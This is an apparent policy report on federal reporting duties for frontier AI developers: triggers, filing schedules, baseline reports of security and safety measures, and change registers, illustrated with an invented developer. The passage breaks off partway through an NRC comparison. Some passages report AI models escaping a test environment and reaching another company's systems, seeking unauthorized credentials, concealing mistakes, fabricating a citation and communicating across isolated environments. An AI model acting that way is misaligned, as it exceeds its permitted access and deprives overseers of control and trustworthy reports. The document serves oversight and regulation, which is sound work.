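BIS may have intended something stricter. In the preamble, it described the seven reports as affirming that the company had "no additions, updates, or changes" to the information in its last report. If Larkfield had described its security team in its October answers, it could not honestly have affirmed that in April. But the preamble is not part of the regulation, and a company's lawyers would probably follow the regulation.

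Large developers would rarely have benefited from this gap. They train so often that they would have had an applicable activity most quarters, and BIS could then have asked about every set of weights they held. The gap matters more for a company that runs short of money, stops developing models or sells its model, which may well also be cutting its security budget. A buyer who acquired only the weights would never have had to notify BIS.

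There is a similar gap for computing clusters. The 2023 order covered anyone who possessed one, but BIS's regulation changed "possess" to "coming into possession", which describes an event. On a literal reading, a company that had owned a large cluster for years would not have had to report it.

Industry groups noticed the same loose wording but worried about having to report too much. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked whether a company would have to keep reporting a cluster it had already reported, and SIIA asked the same about models and clusters in continuous use. CCIA proposed that a company with no new developments should only have to affirm that the model or cluster was still in operation.

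CCIA's idea would close most of the gap if the affirmation also covered safety and security measures. Each quarter, Larkfield would affirm that it still held the model and that these measures had not changed, or state what had changed. It would stop filing once it no longer held the weights. In a quarter without changes, this would take little more work than the affirmation that BIS planned.

It is debatable whether such a duty should last as long as the company holds the weights, because models lose their lead quickly. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. A thief gains little from stealing a model if an equally capable one is free. But this average is based on a general index, and an old closed model might still be better than any open one at a specific task such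 as finding software flaws. Larkfield's layoffs also came only five months after it finished its model. A regulator could let a company stop filing on a model once open models matched its dangerous capabilities, which is a better test than counting quarters with nothing to report.

### What should start and end the duty

Tying the duty to possession keeps developers reporting for as long as they hold a model, but possession is a poor trigger for the duty. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, objected in its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* that an open-source model built by contributors in several countries may have no clear owner or possessor. If possession alone triggered the duty, everyone who downloaded an open-weight model might have to file. The rule would need to exempt people who hold only weights that are already public, since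 no security measure can keep those secret.

Revenue is easy to measure, and California already combines it with computing power in SB 53. A revenue threshold would spare small companies, which would address one of SIIA's concerns about the BIS draft. But few small companies can afford a training run of 10^26 operations, and BIS expected only well-resourced technology companies to exceed its thresholds. A revenue test would also miss a well-funded laboratory that relies on investors and sells nothing.

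The most obvious alternative is to base the trigger on what a model can do. Recent federal bills move toward this approach. The AI Incident Reporting Act would have the Commerce Department designate the models that meet capability thresholds, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. The FRONTIER Act would also base duties on what a system can do, but it had not had a hearing by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

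A model's capabilities are a better measure of its danger than the size of its training run, but they become known too late to trigger a duty to report plans. A capability trigger also rewards weak testing, because a developer that does not look for dangerous capabilities will not find any and so will not have to file. Even if Commerce did the testing itself, it would first have to know that the model existed.

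A regulator could base the reporting trigger on the capability levels that developers already use. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra was the first public model that OpenAI rated "high" for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up the development of new AI. A rule could require a report whenever a developer gives one of its models such a rating, regardless of how much computing power the training took. But OpenAI sets its own levels, and a company could avoid filing by raising its threshold for "high".

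#### Is computing power too poor a proxy?

The Center for Data Innovation argued that computing power is a poor measure of risk because a very large model may be harmless while a smaller one that performs better may be dangerous. It wanted BIS to use performance thresholds and to revise them as the technology changed.

MIRI supported the rule but accepted much of this. It estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If that rate has held since BIS published its proposal in September 2024, a model that took 10^26 operations to train then would take about 10^25 now, and its developer would not have to file. MIRI added that developers can improve a model after its main training run, for instance with fine-tuning or outside tools.

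BIS also did not count the computing power a model uses to answer a question, known as inference. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing inference, gives an example in which a model that answers in one pass might need 10^26 training operations to reach a certain capability. A developer might reach the same capability with 10^24 if the model could reason for longer or try many answers. These figures are illustrative, but they show how a company could stay a hundred times below the threshold.

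Even so, MIRI wanted to keep the threshold as the best measure available. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) supports it as an interim measure that should evolve, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats computing power as most useful for initially selecting models for closer review. That seems right for a rule that only requires a report. If the threshold catches a harmless model, the developer loses some staff time, but if it misses a dangerous one, the government may not know it exists. A second trigger based on capability is therefore worth having despite its faults.

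Regulators would also have to keep revising the threshold, because efficiency gains are a reason to lower it and the growing number of large models is a reason to raise it. When BIS wrote the draft, 10^26 operations exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) cites an estimate of two public models above that threshold in April 2025 and forecasts between 45 and 148 by the end of 2028, with a median of 81. At 10^25 operations, the median forecast is 165. Epoch AI concluded in its own analysis that regulators who use such thresholds must either cope with many models or raise the threshold over time.

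A combined rule would require a company to start filing when it planned a training run above 10^26 operations, or when tests found a listed dangerous capability in a smaller model. The company would then keep filing for as long as it held the weights, unless they were public. The 2024 draft does not contain this combination. Keeping the 10^26 threshold would spare companies an extra calculation, since California uses the same figure. Each different threshold would add another, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts three states that have enacted frontier-AI laws (California, New York and Illinois).

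### What quarterly filing would cost

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year in total. If 15 companies split those hours evenly, each would spend about 333 hours a year, or 83 a quarter, which is roughly two weeks' work for one person.

BIS's figures imply an average of at least 333 hours per company. That minimum comes from dividing the total hours among the largest number of companies in BIS's estimate, and with five companies the average would be 1,000. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce incorrectly described 333 hours as the most that BIS expected a company to need.

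The Chamber, CCIA and SIIA all called the estimate of 83 hours too low. They are probably right, since those hours would have to cover work by many teams. The Chamber listed the people who would have to contribute: those who run the computing infrastructure, those who build and red-team the models, the business staff who forecast customers' needs, and lawyers for each group. But none of the three associations offered its own estimate.

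If the true figure were ten times BIS's estimate, each of 15 companies would spend 3,333 hours a year on reporting, which is less than the work of two full-time employees. At a generous $500 an hour, that would cost each company about $1.7 million a year. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. So the Center for AI Policy's view that the costs are minimal next to the cost of building large models holds even if BIS's estimate is far too low. The reports would still take time from red-team and security specialists, whose time is harder to replace than money.

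CCIA's stronger argument was that BIS would have to read everything it received, and quickly. Fifteen companies filing quarterly would produce up to 60 rounds of questions and answers a year, each with possible corrections and clarifications. SIIA feared that the volume of material would make it less useful to BIS.

Under the Future of Life Institute's proposal for a baseline report, the first filing would take longer than BIS allowed for. A company whose protections then stayed the same could finish each later filing quickly, so filing four times a year would take it much less work than writing four full reports. This cumulative approach would be most burdensome in the first year, whereas the trade associations mostly objected to a burden that returned every quarter.

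### Every three, six or twelve months

The Chamber wanted annual reports, while CCIA and SIIA would have accepted either annual or semi-annual ones. CCIA also wanted 60 days instead of 30 to answer BIS's questions, which would be reasonable with semi-annual filing but would hardly fit a quarterly timetable. Even if BIS sent its questions on the day of the April notification, the answers could arrive as late as 14 June, and one correction and one clarification could extend the exchange into July.

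BIS argued that a quarterly schedule would give the government timely information and let companies plan their work around fixed dates. MIRI agreed that quarterly reporting was generally appropriate and said that reporting less than once every six months would be insufficient. It proposed basing the interval on the typical length of a large training run and shortening it if progress sped up.

The six-month look-ahead is a good reason to take MIRI's limit seriously. With quarterly filing, a run planned well in advance appears in two notifications before it starts, so BIS can see whether the plan has changed. Semi-annual filing would cover each period only once, and annual filing would leave half the year uncovered. A company that filed each April could plan a run in October and finish it in December, and BIS would not hear of it until the following April. BIS could extend the look-ahead to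 12 months, but MIRI pointed out that developers already find it hard to know all their activities six months ahead.

The pace of releases in 2026 is another argument against annual filing. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports, from Epoch AI's data, that the lead on Epoch's capability index has changed 17 times since February 2024, and that the median leader stayed on top for about seven weeks. A quarter is almost twice that long, and a year about seven times. An official who relied on annual reports would spend much of the year reading about models that others had overtaken.

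These figures overstate how often any one company needs to report, because the lead usually passes between companies. A single developer's timetable is a better guide. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came out in between. On the 2024 calendar, the September model would have been public before the 15 October notification, and the November model before the 15 January one. A report covering July to December would have arrived after both releases, when the September model was already out of date.

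Quarterly filing would have put a filing date between the two releases, but it would not have guaranteed a report before either. GPT-6.2 Astra came out 33 days after one filing date and 59 days before the next. IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* warned in 2024 that quarterly reports might miss rapid breakthroughs and asked for additional reports between filing dates.

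For some releases, the trigger for filing would matter more than the schedule. A developer can make a new version by training an existing model further, and the extra training may use far fewer than 10^26 operations. That training would then not be an applicable activity under the 2024 text, so the company might have nothing to notify the regulator about even if it had to file every month.

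## Writing the first report: all measures in place to date

A trigger and a filing date ensure that a developer reports to the regulator, but the regulator learns only what the developer has to include. Under the 2024 text, two companies that each plan to start a training run of 3 × 10^26 operations in May could send BIS notifications that look the same, even if they will protect their models very differently. One might keep the finished model on isolated servers that a dozen people can access, while the other might rent space in a data centre where several hundred staff and contractors could copy the weights.

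The Future of Life Institute based its case for a baseline report on this problem. The argument takes up only a few sentences of its 2024 reply to BIS:

1. A report on one quarter's activities and the company's near-term plans has limited use without context.
2. The leading companies have developed protections against misuse, theft and tampering, but to varying extents.
3. How far a company has got with its protections has a significant bearing on any activity it plans.
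4. The government therefore needs to know about past activities and the measures already in place, as well as about new activities.

The institute gave no evidence that protections vary between companies, and BIS could hardly have checked the claim from public documents, since developers publish little about their security. The claim is plausible, though, and baseline reports would be a good way to test it.

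Whether protections affect the importance of an activity depends on what the government has to decide. If BIS only wants to know how many American companies are building large models, to judge whether to stimulate development, it does not need to know how they guard their servers. It does need that information if the Defense Department is choosing a model for a weapon system, or if an official wants to estimate how easily a hostile state could steal a model. In the Federal Register, BIS gave both kinds of reason for the reports, so the institute's argument applies to part of what BIS wanted and is weak for the rest.

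The argument also doesn't explain why BIS needed a baseline report to get the context. BIS could have asked for a full description every quarter, or only about the protections around each newly reported run. Full descriptions would probably be repetitive, because a company is unlikely to rebuild its security every three months. Asking only about new runs could miss the finished models that a thief would most want to steal. A full first report, followed by reports of changes, avoids both problems.

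A list of the models that the company still holds would be a better starting point for the first report than the summary of applicable activities that the institute proposes. The summary would omit a dangerous model that the company trained with less computing power or bought from someone else, and it would include failed runs that left nothing worth stealing.

### What BIS would still have missed

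BIS could have learned about some existing measures through its questions, and its January 2024 survey provided a partial baseline for the companies that answered. But that baseline is now nearly three years old. The rule never took effect, so it never required companies to update their answers, and a new rule would have to collect a new baseline from every company.

New entrants would have had no survey answers to build on, and would have seen BIS's instructions on the format of their answers only after notifying it. So what BIS learned about their existing measures would have depended on how an official phrased the questions that quarter. Publishing the format in advance would let companies start drafting early and make their answers easier to compare.

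BIS could also easily have overlooked some measures, because its main subjects were narrow. The training protections had to concern the integrity of the training process, the security measures had to protect the weights, and the safety measures had to be associated with red-team testing. Monitoring how a company's own engineers use an unreleased model may not fit any of these subjects, and a plan for shutting down a misbehaving model doesn't clearly fit either. BIS could have asked about such measures under its last subject, "other information", but only if an official thought of them.

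### Eight fields for a baseline report

No agency has issued a form for a baseline report, and the institute did not propose one. The eight fields in the table are illustrative. They combine the subjects in BIS's draft with ideas from *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint for federal law from the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI).

| Field | Did BIS's draft oblige it to ask? |
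|---|---|
| Models, and where their weights are | Yes, about ownership and possession |
| Protection of weights and of training | Yes |
| Staff and contractor access | Partly, as a protection for the weights |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Yes, as red-team results |
| Deployment safeguards | Partly, if associated with red-team testing |
| Monitoring of internal use | Only as "other information" |
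| Incident response | Only as "other information" |
| The developer's own risk thresholds | Only as "other information" |

Some companies may have to write much of this down anyway. In September 2026 leading developers made four voluntary commitments with the White House. According to *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, each company promised internal controls to monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour, an internal team to implement the controls, an external auditor, and a board committee to oversee the team. Hashim, Irwin and Ford report in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that a White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire their auditors. An auditor will need a description of the controls, which the company could reuse in a baseline report.

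### Models and where their weights are

A useful answer lists every model the company holds that meets the threshold or has shown a listed dangerous capability. For each, it gives the date training ended, the computing power used, and whether the model is still in training, in internal use, on sale or in storage. It then states where every full copy of the weights is kept, who owns the copy and who runs the building.

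"Every copy" has to include versions that customers never see, because a company that listed only its commercial products might leave out its most dangerous files. During training, a company saves intermediate versions, called checkpoints, so that it can restart after a fault. It may also keep a version without refusal training so that its red team can measure what the model can do. That version would be more convenient for a thief than the public one, because the thief would not need to train the refusals away.

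An answer such as "We own all our models and store them with leading cloud providers" could be true but would be empty, because an official could not tell from it how many copies exist.

### Protection of weights and of training

The report should describe how the company encrypts the weight files, which routes lead out of the servers that hold them, and what would stop or slow someone trying to send a copy out. It should also cover tampering with training, because someone who can change the training data or code might plant a hidden behaviour in the model without stealing anything. The company should state who can change the data and code, who approves the changes, and whether it could later reconstruct what happened.

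The regulator needs a common scale for security. Companies often describe theirs only as "industry-leading," but two companies can both claim this while preparing for very different attackers.

RAND, an American research organisation, published a suitable one in May 2024, in a report on protecting model weights from theft. It has five security levels, each defined by the strongest attacker that the protections would probably stop:

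| Level | Attacker | Approximate resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal gang or an insider | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state hacking agency, in a standard operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
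| 5 | One of the most capable states, in a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The difference between levels 3 and 4 is especially important for national defence, because a company at level 3 expects to stop criminals but not a foreign intelligence service. RAND recommended measures for each level and warned that protection against the most capable states would take years of further work. Google DeepMind has since used the scale in its safety framework to recommend stronger security for models with more dangerous capabilities.

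A level is only useful if the company explains the reasoning behind it. Nobody can directly measure whether a data centre would survive a year of attacks by a foreign intelligence service, so the level is the company's judgement of its own work. The company should give a separate level for each site that holds a full copy of the model, since a thief will choose the weakest, and name the main reason each site does not reach the next level. It should also give the version of the scale and the date of the assessment. The date matters because AI tools may let a small gang do what once took a hundred people, which could lower a site's level without any change to its defences.

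The scale measures protection against theft by people, which is only part of what this field covers. A high level does not show that the training data are free of tampering or that the company could contain its own models. According to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI*, in July 2026 OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation escaped a restricted test environment and accessed systems belonging to another company, Hugging Face. The developer should therefore describe separately what keeps a model inside its test environment.

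### Staff, contractors and AI agents with access

A useful description of access controls gives the number of people who can copy the model's weights, the number who can only run the model, and how many in each group are contractors. Without these numbers, "We grant access on a need-to-know basis" is uninformative, because a company can decide that 2,000 people need to know. The description also covers who approves access, whether one person acting alone can export the weights, and how quickly the company removes access when someone leaves.

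By 2026, a count of who had access had to include AI agents as well as people. Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* reports that Anthropic has roughly 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering work inside the company at any given time. An agent is a model that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment, and it needs permissions to do this, much as an employee would. In the same week, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had sought credentials they weren't authorized to have. A company that reported access for 40 engineers but left out thousands of agents would badly mislead the regulator.

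### Dangerous-capability tests and deployment safeguards

The five risk areas in ARI's blueprint would make a better checklist than BIS's narrower list of red-team subjects:

- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats;
- offensive cyber capability;
- automated AI research and development;
- harmful manipulation, such as large influence operations by foreign states;
- autonomy, including a model's pursuit of goals its developer did not intend and loss of human control over it.

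The developer would have to write something under each heading, even if only "not tested". Otherwise, if the report left out manipulation, a reader might assume that the model had passed.

For each test, a useful entry states which version of the model the testers used, what tools and how much time they had, what result would have caused concern, and what they found. It must also make clear whether the safeguards were on. If a model with its safeguards on refuses 200 questions about nerve agents, the test shows that it refuses such questions, but not what it knows or what someone who stole it could get from it. ARI would also have developers explain why their test methods are sufficient. This is a good question for a baseline report because a general claim such as "Extensive red-teaming found no significant risk" would not answer it. Raw test data and details of the testers can support the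 entry, but the baseline report should make sense without them.

Deployment safeguards are the protections around a model once outsiders can use it, including refusal training, separate programs that screen questions and answers, customer identity checks, and account suspensions. The company should name each safeguard and say how often testers got past it, rather than refer only to "multiple layers of protection". It should also say which safeguards apply to which product, because a model may have strong screening on the company's own website but weaker screening when a business customer reaches it through a cloud provider. If the company has relaxed the safeguards for any customers, it should list them.

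Public documents help most with these two fields. Developers usually release a major model with a system card that describes its test results and safeguards, and ARI would require them to publish this information at release. However, a system card normally covers one model or a small group of models, while a baseline report covers everything the company holds, including models it may never release. Public documents also seldom reveal where copies of the weights are, how many people can copy them, or which known weaknesses the company has yet to fix. Developers have good reason to keep these details from thieves, so the details belong in a confidential report. They are the main information it could add to what an official can already read.

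### Monitoring how AI works inside the company

The report should state which models the developer's own staff use and for what work, what those models may do without a person's approval, and how much of their activity someone checks.

"We monitor internal use for safety" leaves out almost all of this. Anthropic gave a better answer in September 2026 when, according to Scripps News, it said that 6% to 12% of its computing resources go to safety monitoring, depending on the task. That share is useful evidence of effort, and an official could track whether it falls. But a company could use 12% of its computing power on monitoring that misses the most dangerous behaviour, so the official would also want to know what the monitoring covers and what it has caught.

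The most important internal use may be the development of new models. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, reported on 26 October 2026 that a framework from Americans for Responsible Innovation would require firms to disclose such uses. The group's August blueprint had already described quarterly disclosures of this kind. The October framework may differ, but the blueprint shows what the disclosures could contain.

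ARI singles out AI research because faster research could speed up progress in every other area of risk, and because human oversight tends to shrink as automation grows. Under the blueprint, each developer would divide its research and development into four broad categories and state what share of the computing power in each went to autonomous work. Estimates such as the number of researcher hours that AI had replaced would only be a supplement, since they are harder to audit. The developer would also report what share of the autonomous output a person had examined, and whether its oversight met these conditions:

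- people can and do intervene before the AI's output goes into wider research work;
- the output is not so large or so fast that a supervisor can no longer assess each action;
- the supervisor has enough information and resources to verify that the system is safe;
- the review procedures keep people in real control of decisions that the AI makes autonomously.

Anthropic's published figures show why the measures need common definitions. The company said in September that its model Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development, up from effectively zero in February, and takes some part in 90%. It counts Claude as leading a task when Claude takes a general instruction through to a finished result while a person mainly reviews and approves. Another company with the same practices could honestly report a much higher or lower figure by defining "leads" differently. "Reviews" could also mean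 an hour of careful reading or a single click. If one person could properly follow 20 agents, a company with 30,000 agents would need 1,500 people on duty at all times. A company with far fewer people on duty for that many agents would have to explain what it relied on instead.

Shares of computing power are easier to audit, but they can also mislead, because a model might use far less computing power to rewrite its successor's training code than to repeat routine experiments. A baseline report should therefore also list the important decisions that AI systems make without approval, such as changing training code or choosing which safety tests to run.

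The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a House bill from August 2026, would give the government less information. According to MeriTalk, federal evaluators could ask developers to estimate how much work AI completes without human review, and to share the methods behind those estimates. However, the office of one of the bill's sponsors said that participation in the evaluations would remain voluntary, so a developer could presumably decline.

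### Incident response and the developer's thresholds

For incident response, the regulator needs to know who can order a model's shutdown, how long it takes to cut off an account, an agent or a whole data centre, and when the company last practised. The company should also list past incidents and what it changed after each. The regulator can't tell from "A dedicated team is available around the clock" whether the team could act in time.

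Besides the search for credentials, the six incidents that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 included models concealing mistakes, fabricating a citation, uploading files to the public internet and communicating between environments meant to be isolated, according to Scripps News. In a baseline report, OpenAI would add which model was involved in each case, how long the behaviour went on before anyone noticed, which measure had failed, and whether the same weakness existed elsewhere. OpenAI disclosed these incidents voluntarily. A regulator should not treat a long list as proof of poor safety, because a company that reports no incidents may have excellent protections or may not be looking for problems.

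The last field covers the thresholds at which a developer has promised to add protections or stop. ARI would have developers define these thresholds by a model's behaviour or test results, include the conditions for halting development or deployment, and state when they would notify the federal government. An invented example is: "If a model completes half of our network-attack tasks without help, we will not release it until outside testers have tried for two weeks to get past its safeguards and failed. Our current model completes 38%." An official could tell from this how close the company was to its own limit. A commitment such as "We will take appropriate action if risks become unacceptable" is less useful because the company can decide later what it meant.

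Developers can change their own thresholds, so the baseline report should include each threshold's exact wording and date. An official could then see whether a company had later raised "half" to "three-quarters". ARI goes further and would have the government set minimum standards that could not be weakened from one review to the next. Its blueprint would put most of a developer's safety measures in a published framework and reserve the confidential quarterly filing for AI research. A company could attach that framework to its baseline report to save work, but it would still need to say where its practice had fallen short. For example, a company with a sound policy on access may be months behind in applying it.

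### The same entry in a vague and a usable version

Larkfield, the invented developer, finished training its new model in September. Suppose that a rule requiring baseline reports took effect in time for 15 October. A vague entry on the protection of its weights might read:

> At Larkfield, we encrypt our model weights, store them in secure facilities and limit access to authorised staff who need it. Our security programme follows industry best practice, and we review it continually.

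The company's lawyers would probably like this version, because it contains almost nothing that anyone could prove false. A usable entry would look more like this, with every detail invented:

| Question | Larkfield's answer on 15 October |
|---|---|
| Which versions of the model do you hold? | The release version, a version without refusal training for our red team, and 14 checkpoints. |
| Where are they? | Ohio: all versions, in a data centre that we lease. Oregon: a backup of the release version, in a building that a contractor runs. |
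| How do you encrypt the weights? | We encrypt the stored files and hold the keys ourselves. We have to decrypt the weights while the model runs. |
| Who can copy the weights? | Eleven employees. No contractors or AI agents have this permission. About 400 agents can run the model without access to its files. |
| Can one person export them alone? | Normally two people must approve. Three engineers can act alone in an outage, and have done so twice since September. |
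| What would slow a theft? | The Ohio servers can send out no more than 20 gigabytes a day. The release version takes up 2,000 gigabytes. |
| How many security staff do you have? | Twenty-four. At least one is watching for alerts at any hour. |
| Which RAND level do you claim? | Ohio: level 3, after an outside firm tested it in August. Oregon: level 2, by our own assessment. |
| What are the known weaknesses? | Oregon has no limit on outgoing data. We plan to install one by 30 November. |

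From the usable version, an official can calculate that copying the release version of the model out of Ohio, at 20 gigabytes a day, would take at least 100 days, which would give the monitoring staff a fair chance of noticing. The official can also see that Oregon holds the same model with no such limit, which makes it the easier place to steal from. An official could not see this weakness in the vague version, even though every sentence in it may be true.

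The answers also give the regulator specific facts to compare with later reports. If Larkfield lost half its security staff in February, the figure of 24 would be out of date and the company would have to correct it. The vague entry that the company takes security seriously would presumably still be true, so the company could submit it again unchanged.

Larkfield may find some of the questions hard to answer. A company that has grown quickly may not know how many people can copy its weights, and it should be able to write "not known" and give a date by which it will find out. That would be more useful to an official than a confident guess, and the company would have found a problem worth fixing.

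BIS's 2024 draft would have let the agency send back an incomplete answer, but it did not define "incomplete", so Larkfield could argue that its vague paragraph covered the subject. That argument would be much weaker if the form had a separate box for the number of people with access and Larkfield had left it empty.

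## Recording each quarter's changes

A baseline report starts to go out of date as soon as the company files it. Under the Future of Life Institute's proposal, later reports would contain only changes, so the regulator would have to work out which measures are currently in force by starting with those in force at the previous report, adding new ones, removing discontinued ones, and applying any alterations.

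In symbols, let M₀ be the set of measures in the baseline report, A₁ the set that the company adds in the following quarter, and R₁ the set that it removes. The set in force at the end of that quarter is then:

M₁ = (M₀ − R₁) + A₁

Changing a measure counts as removing the old version and adding the new one. The next quarter starts from M₁, so after two years the regulator's understanding of the current measures depends on the baseline report and eight change reports. A mistake in any of these nine reports can make that understanding wrong.

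BIS wrote in the Federal Register that companies would report "additions, updates, or changes" after its 2024 survey, but it did not mention removals. A removal is a change, but it is the kind a company has least reason to volunteer, so a new rule should name it.

### What to record for each change

The procedure here, like the baseline form, is illustrative. The company keeps a register that lists every measure in its baseline report and names an employee responsible for each. Before each filing date:

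1. The reporting team asks each responsible employee whether the measure has changed since the last report.
2. The team writes an entry for every change, including any that the company has already reversed, and for every planned measure that is late.
3. It applies the changes to the register.
4. A senior officer signs the report, with a statement about the measures that have not changed.

Each entry has six fields:

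| Field | What the company writes |
|---|---|
| Identifier | A number that stays with the measure for good. The company never reuses it, even after removing the measure. |
| Status | Added, strengthened, weakened, removed, planned or overdue |
| Effective date | The day the change took effect, which may be weeks after a manager approved it |
| Reason | Why the company made the change |
| Models affected | Every model that relies on the measure, including finished ones in storage and ones the company plans to train |
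| Evidence | Something an official could ask to see, such as a server log or a test result |

Giving each measure a permanent identification number prevents confusion when a company reorganises. Otherwise, if "export controls" disappears from one report and "release governance" appears in the next, an official cannot tell whether the company has renamed a measure or replaced it with a weaker one.

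Companies will probably argue most about the status. Suppose a developer replaces people who read 5% of its AI agents' activity with a program that scans all of it but misses subtle problems. The developer would like to call this "strengthened", which is partly true. When a change improves a measure in one way and weakens it in another, the company should file two entries under the same number so that the improvement does not hide the loss.

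The "overdue" status is needed because a planned measure provides no protection until it takes effect. Without it, a company could list the same measure as "planned" for years.

### One missing entry and three wrong reports

Larkfield, the invented developer, filed its baseline report on 15 October. The table shows changes to five of its measures in the next three reports. A dash means Larkfield reported no change.

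| Measure | Baseline, 15 October | 15 January | 15 April | 15 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-01: limit on data leaving the Ohio servers | 20 gigabytes a day | – | – | – |
| L-02: two people must approve an export of weights | In force, but three engineers can act alone in an outage | – | – | Strengthened: exception ended 4 May |
| L-03: security staff | 24 people | – | Weakened: 12 people since 20 February | – |
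| L-04: limit on data leaving the Oregon servers | Planned for 30 November | Overdue: new date 28 February | Added 26 February | – |
| L-05: program that screens questions about pathogens | In force for all users | – | – | Weakened: does not apply to 30 university laboratories since 1 June |

The first row is wrong. In November Larkfield began using its Ohio chips to serve customers, and by December the traffic was reaching the daily limit. Engineers switched the limit off on 10 December, planning to set a higher one, but they forgot, and nobody told the reporting team.

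An official who applies the rule in July will count five measures in force, when Larkfield has four. Every entry in the April and July reports is true, but each report covers only what has changed since the one before, so neither can correct the mistake carried over from January's report.

The mistake also affects how the official interprets the true entries. In April the official has to decide whether to worry that Larkfield has lost half its security staff. According to the register, a thief would need 100 days to copy the 2,000-gigabyte model out of Ohio, and 12 people might well notice in that time. But if the Ohio site has a connection of 10 gigabits per second, the thief could copy the model in about 27 minutes.

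Such mistakes become likely as a register grows. Suppose a company's register lists 40 measures, and each has a 1% chance per quarter of changing without a report. If the chances are independent, the whole register has about a 67% chance (0.99^40) of still being correct after one quarter, and about a 20% chance (0.99^160) after four.

A company can correct errors in the register with a full restatement, describing all its measures afresh. It has to check the servers, the staff list and the software directly, because copying the register would repeat the errors. If it did this annually, an error would last about a year at most. The company could instead check a quarter of its measures before each filing. This would spread the work evenly, but there would be no single date on which the regulator knew the whole register was correct.

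When Larkfield finds the missing limit, it should file a correction that gives the date the error began. The official can then reconsider decisions that relied on the wrong reports, such as the one about the layoffs. BIS's 2024 draft provided for corrections only when BIS found a filing incomplete, and did not require companies to report mistakes they discovered themselves.

### Which changes are large enough to report

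A developer makes thousands of small changes to its software and staff in a quarter, and a report that listed them all would be too long to use. One workable test is to report a change only if it makes a statement in the last report untrue. Larkfield doesn't have to report replacing one security guard with another, because its figure of 24 is still right. It does have to file an entry if it lets a contractor copy the weights, because its answer about who has access is then wrong.

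The company can apply this test without judging how dangerous a change is, so it has less room to justify not reporting it. But the test achieves little if the baseline report is vague, because a vague report contains few facts that could become untrue.

Figures that change constantly need a reporting threshold, such as 10%. The company should measure the change from the last figure it reported, not from the previous quarter's actual figure. Suppose Larkfield loses 9% of its security staff every quarter. If it compares each quarter with the one before, it never has to report the losses, even though they reach 31% after a year. Comparing with the last reported figure would require a report in the second quarter, when the loss reaches 17%.

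Refusal training needs a different approach, since a developer may adjust it with every update to a model. An official would learn more from knowing that testers got past the refusals in 4% of attempts last quarter and 9% this quarter than from reading 50 entries that each describe an adjustment. The two rates are comparable only if the testers used the same methods both times.

### When the measure stays the same but the model improves

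A measure can become inadequate even if it doesn't change. Suppose Larkfield's screening program stops 95% of attempts to get help growing a pathogen, so 50 in 1,000 succeed. Larkfield then releases a more capable version of the model. The program still stops 95% of attempts, but the 50 that succeed now get answers good enough to follow, whereas the earlier version's answers were vague.

Larkfield did not change the program, so "weakened" would be wrong, but "no change" would be misleading about the risk because the model has improved. The best solution is probably to report that improvement as the change. Larkfield would then list the measures the model depends on and state whether each is still sufficient and what new test supports that view. It would need new tests because the old ones were run on a less capable model.

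Staff would have to reassess their measures when the developer releases a new model, gives an existing model new tools or lets it reason for longer, and when an outsider publishes a way around a common safeguard. This takes more work than confirming that the measures are still in place, but a register that records only whether a measure exists could remain correct for years while the measure became steadily less effective.

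### Why "no change" needs a signature

If Larkfield reports nothing about the Ohio limit, an official cannot tell whether someone confirmed it was still in force or nobody checked. BIS would have accepted "a simple notification" from companies with nothing to add since their last report. The draft regulation did not specify who in the company had to send it.

A signed statement is more useful if it records how the company reached its answer. Larkfield's statement in April might have read:

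> We asked the employees responsible for the five measures whether anything had changed since 15 January. Four replied. L-03 and L-04 have changed, as described above, and L-02 and L-05 have not. We could not confirm L-01 because the engineer responsible for it left in February.

This would have led the official to the missing limit three months after Larkfield's first wrong report. A bare "no other changes" would not.

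An executive who signs the statement has a personal reason to ask how the staff know it is true, and the regulator would have someone to question if it turned out to be false. However, executives sign many documents without reading them closely, and a signature does not prove that a limit is switched on.

### How American nuclear plants report changes

Owners of American nuclear power plants have used a cumulative system since the early 1980s. A plant's baseline is its final safety analysis report, which the owner submits when applying for an operating licence. The report describes the plant and its procedures, and it analyses what would happen in various accidents. Two Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rules cover later changes.

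The first, 10 CFR 50.59, determines which changes the owner can make on its own authority. The eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, which reproduces the rule as of July 2026, defines a change as "a modification or addition to, or removal from" the plant or its procedures that affects how a safety function works or how the owner has shown that it will work.

The owner must get a licence amendment before making a change that meets any of eight tests. Four of them ask whether the change would cause more than a minimal increase in:

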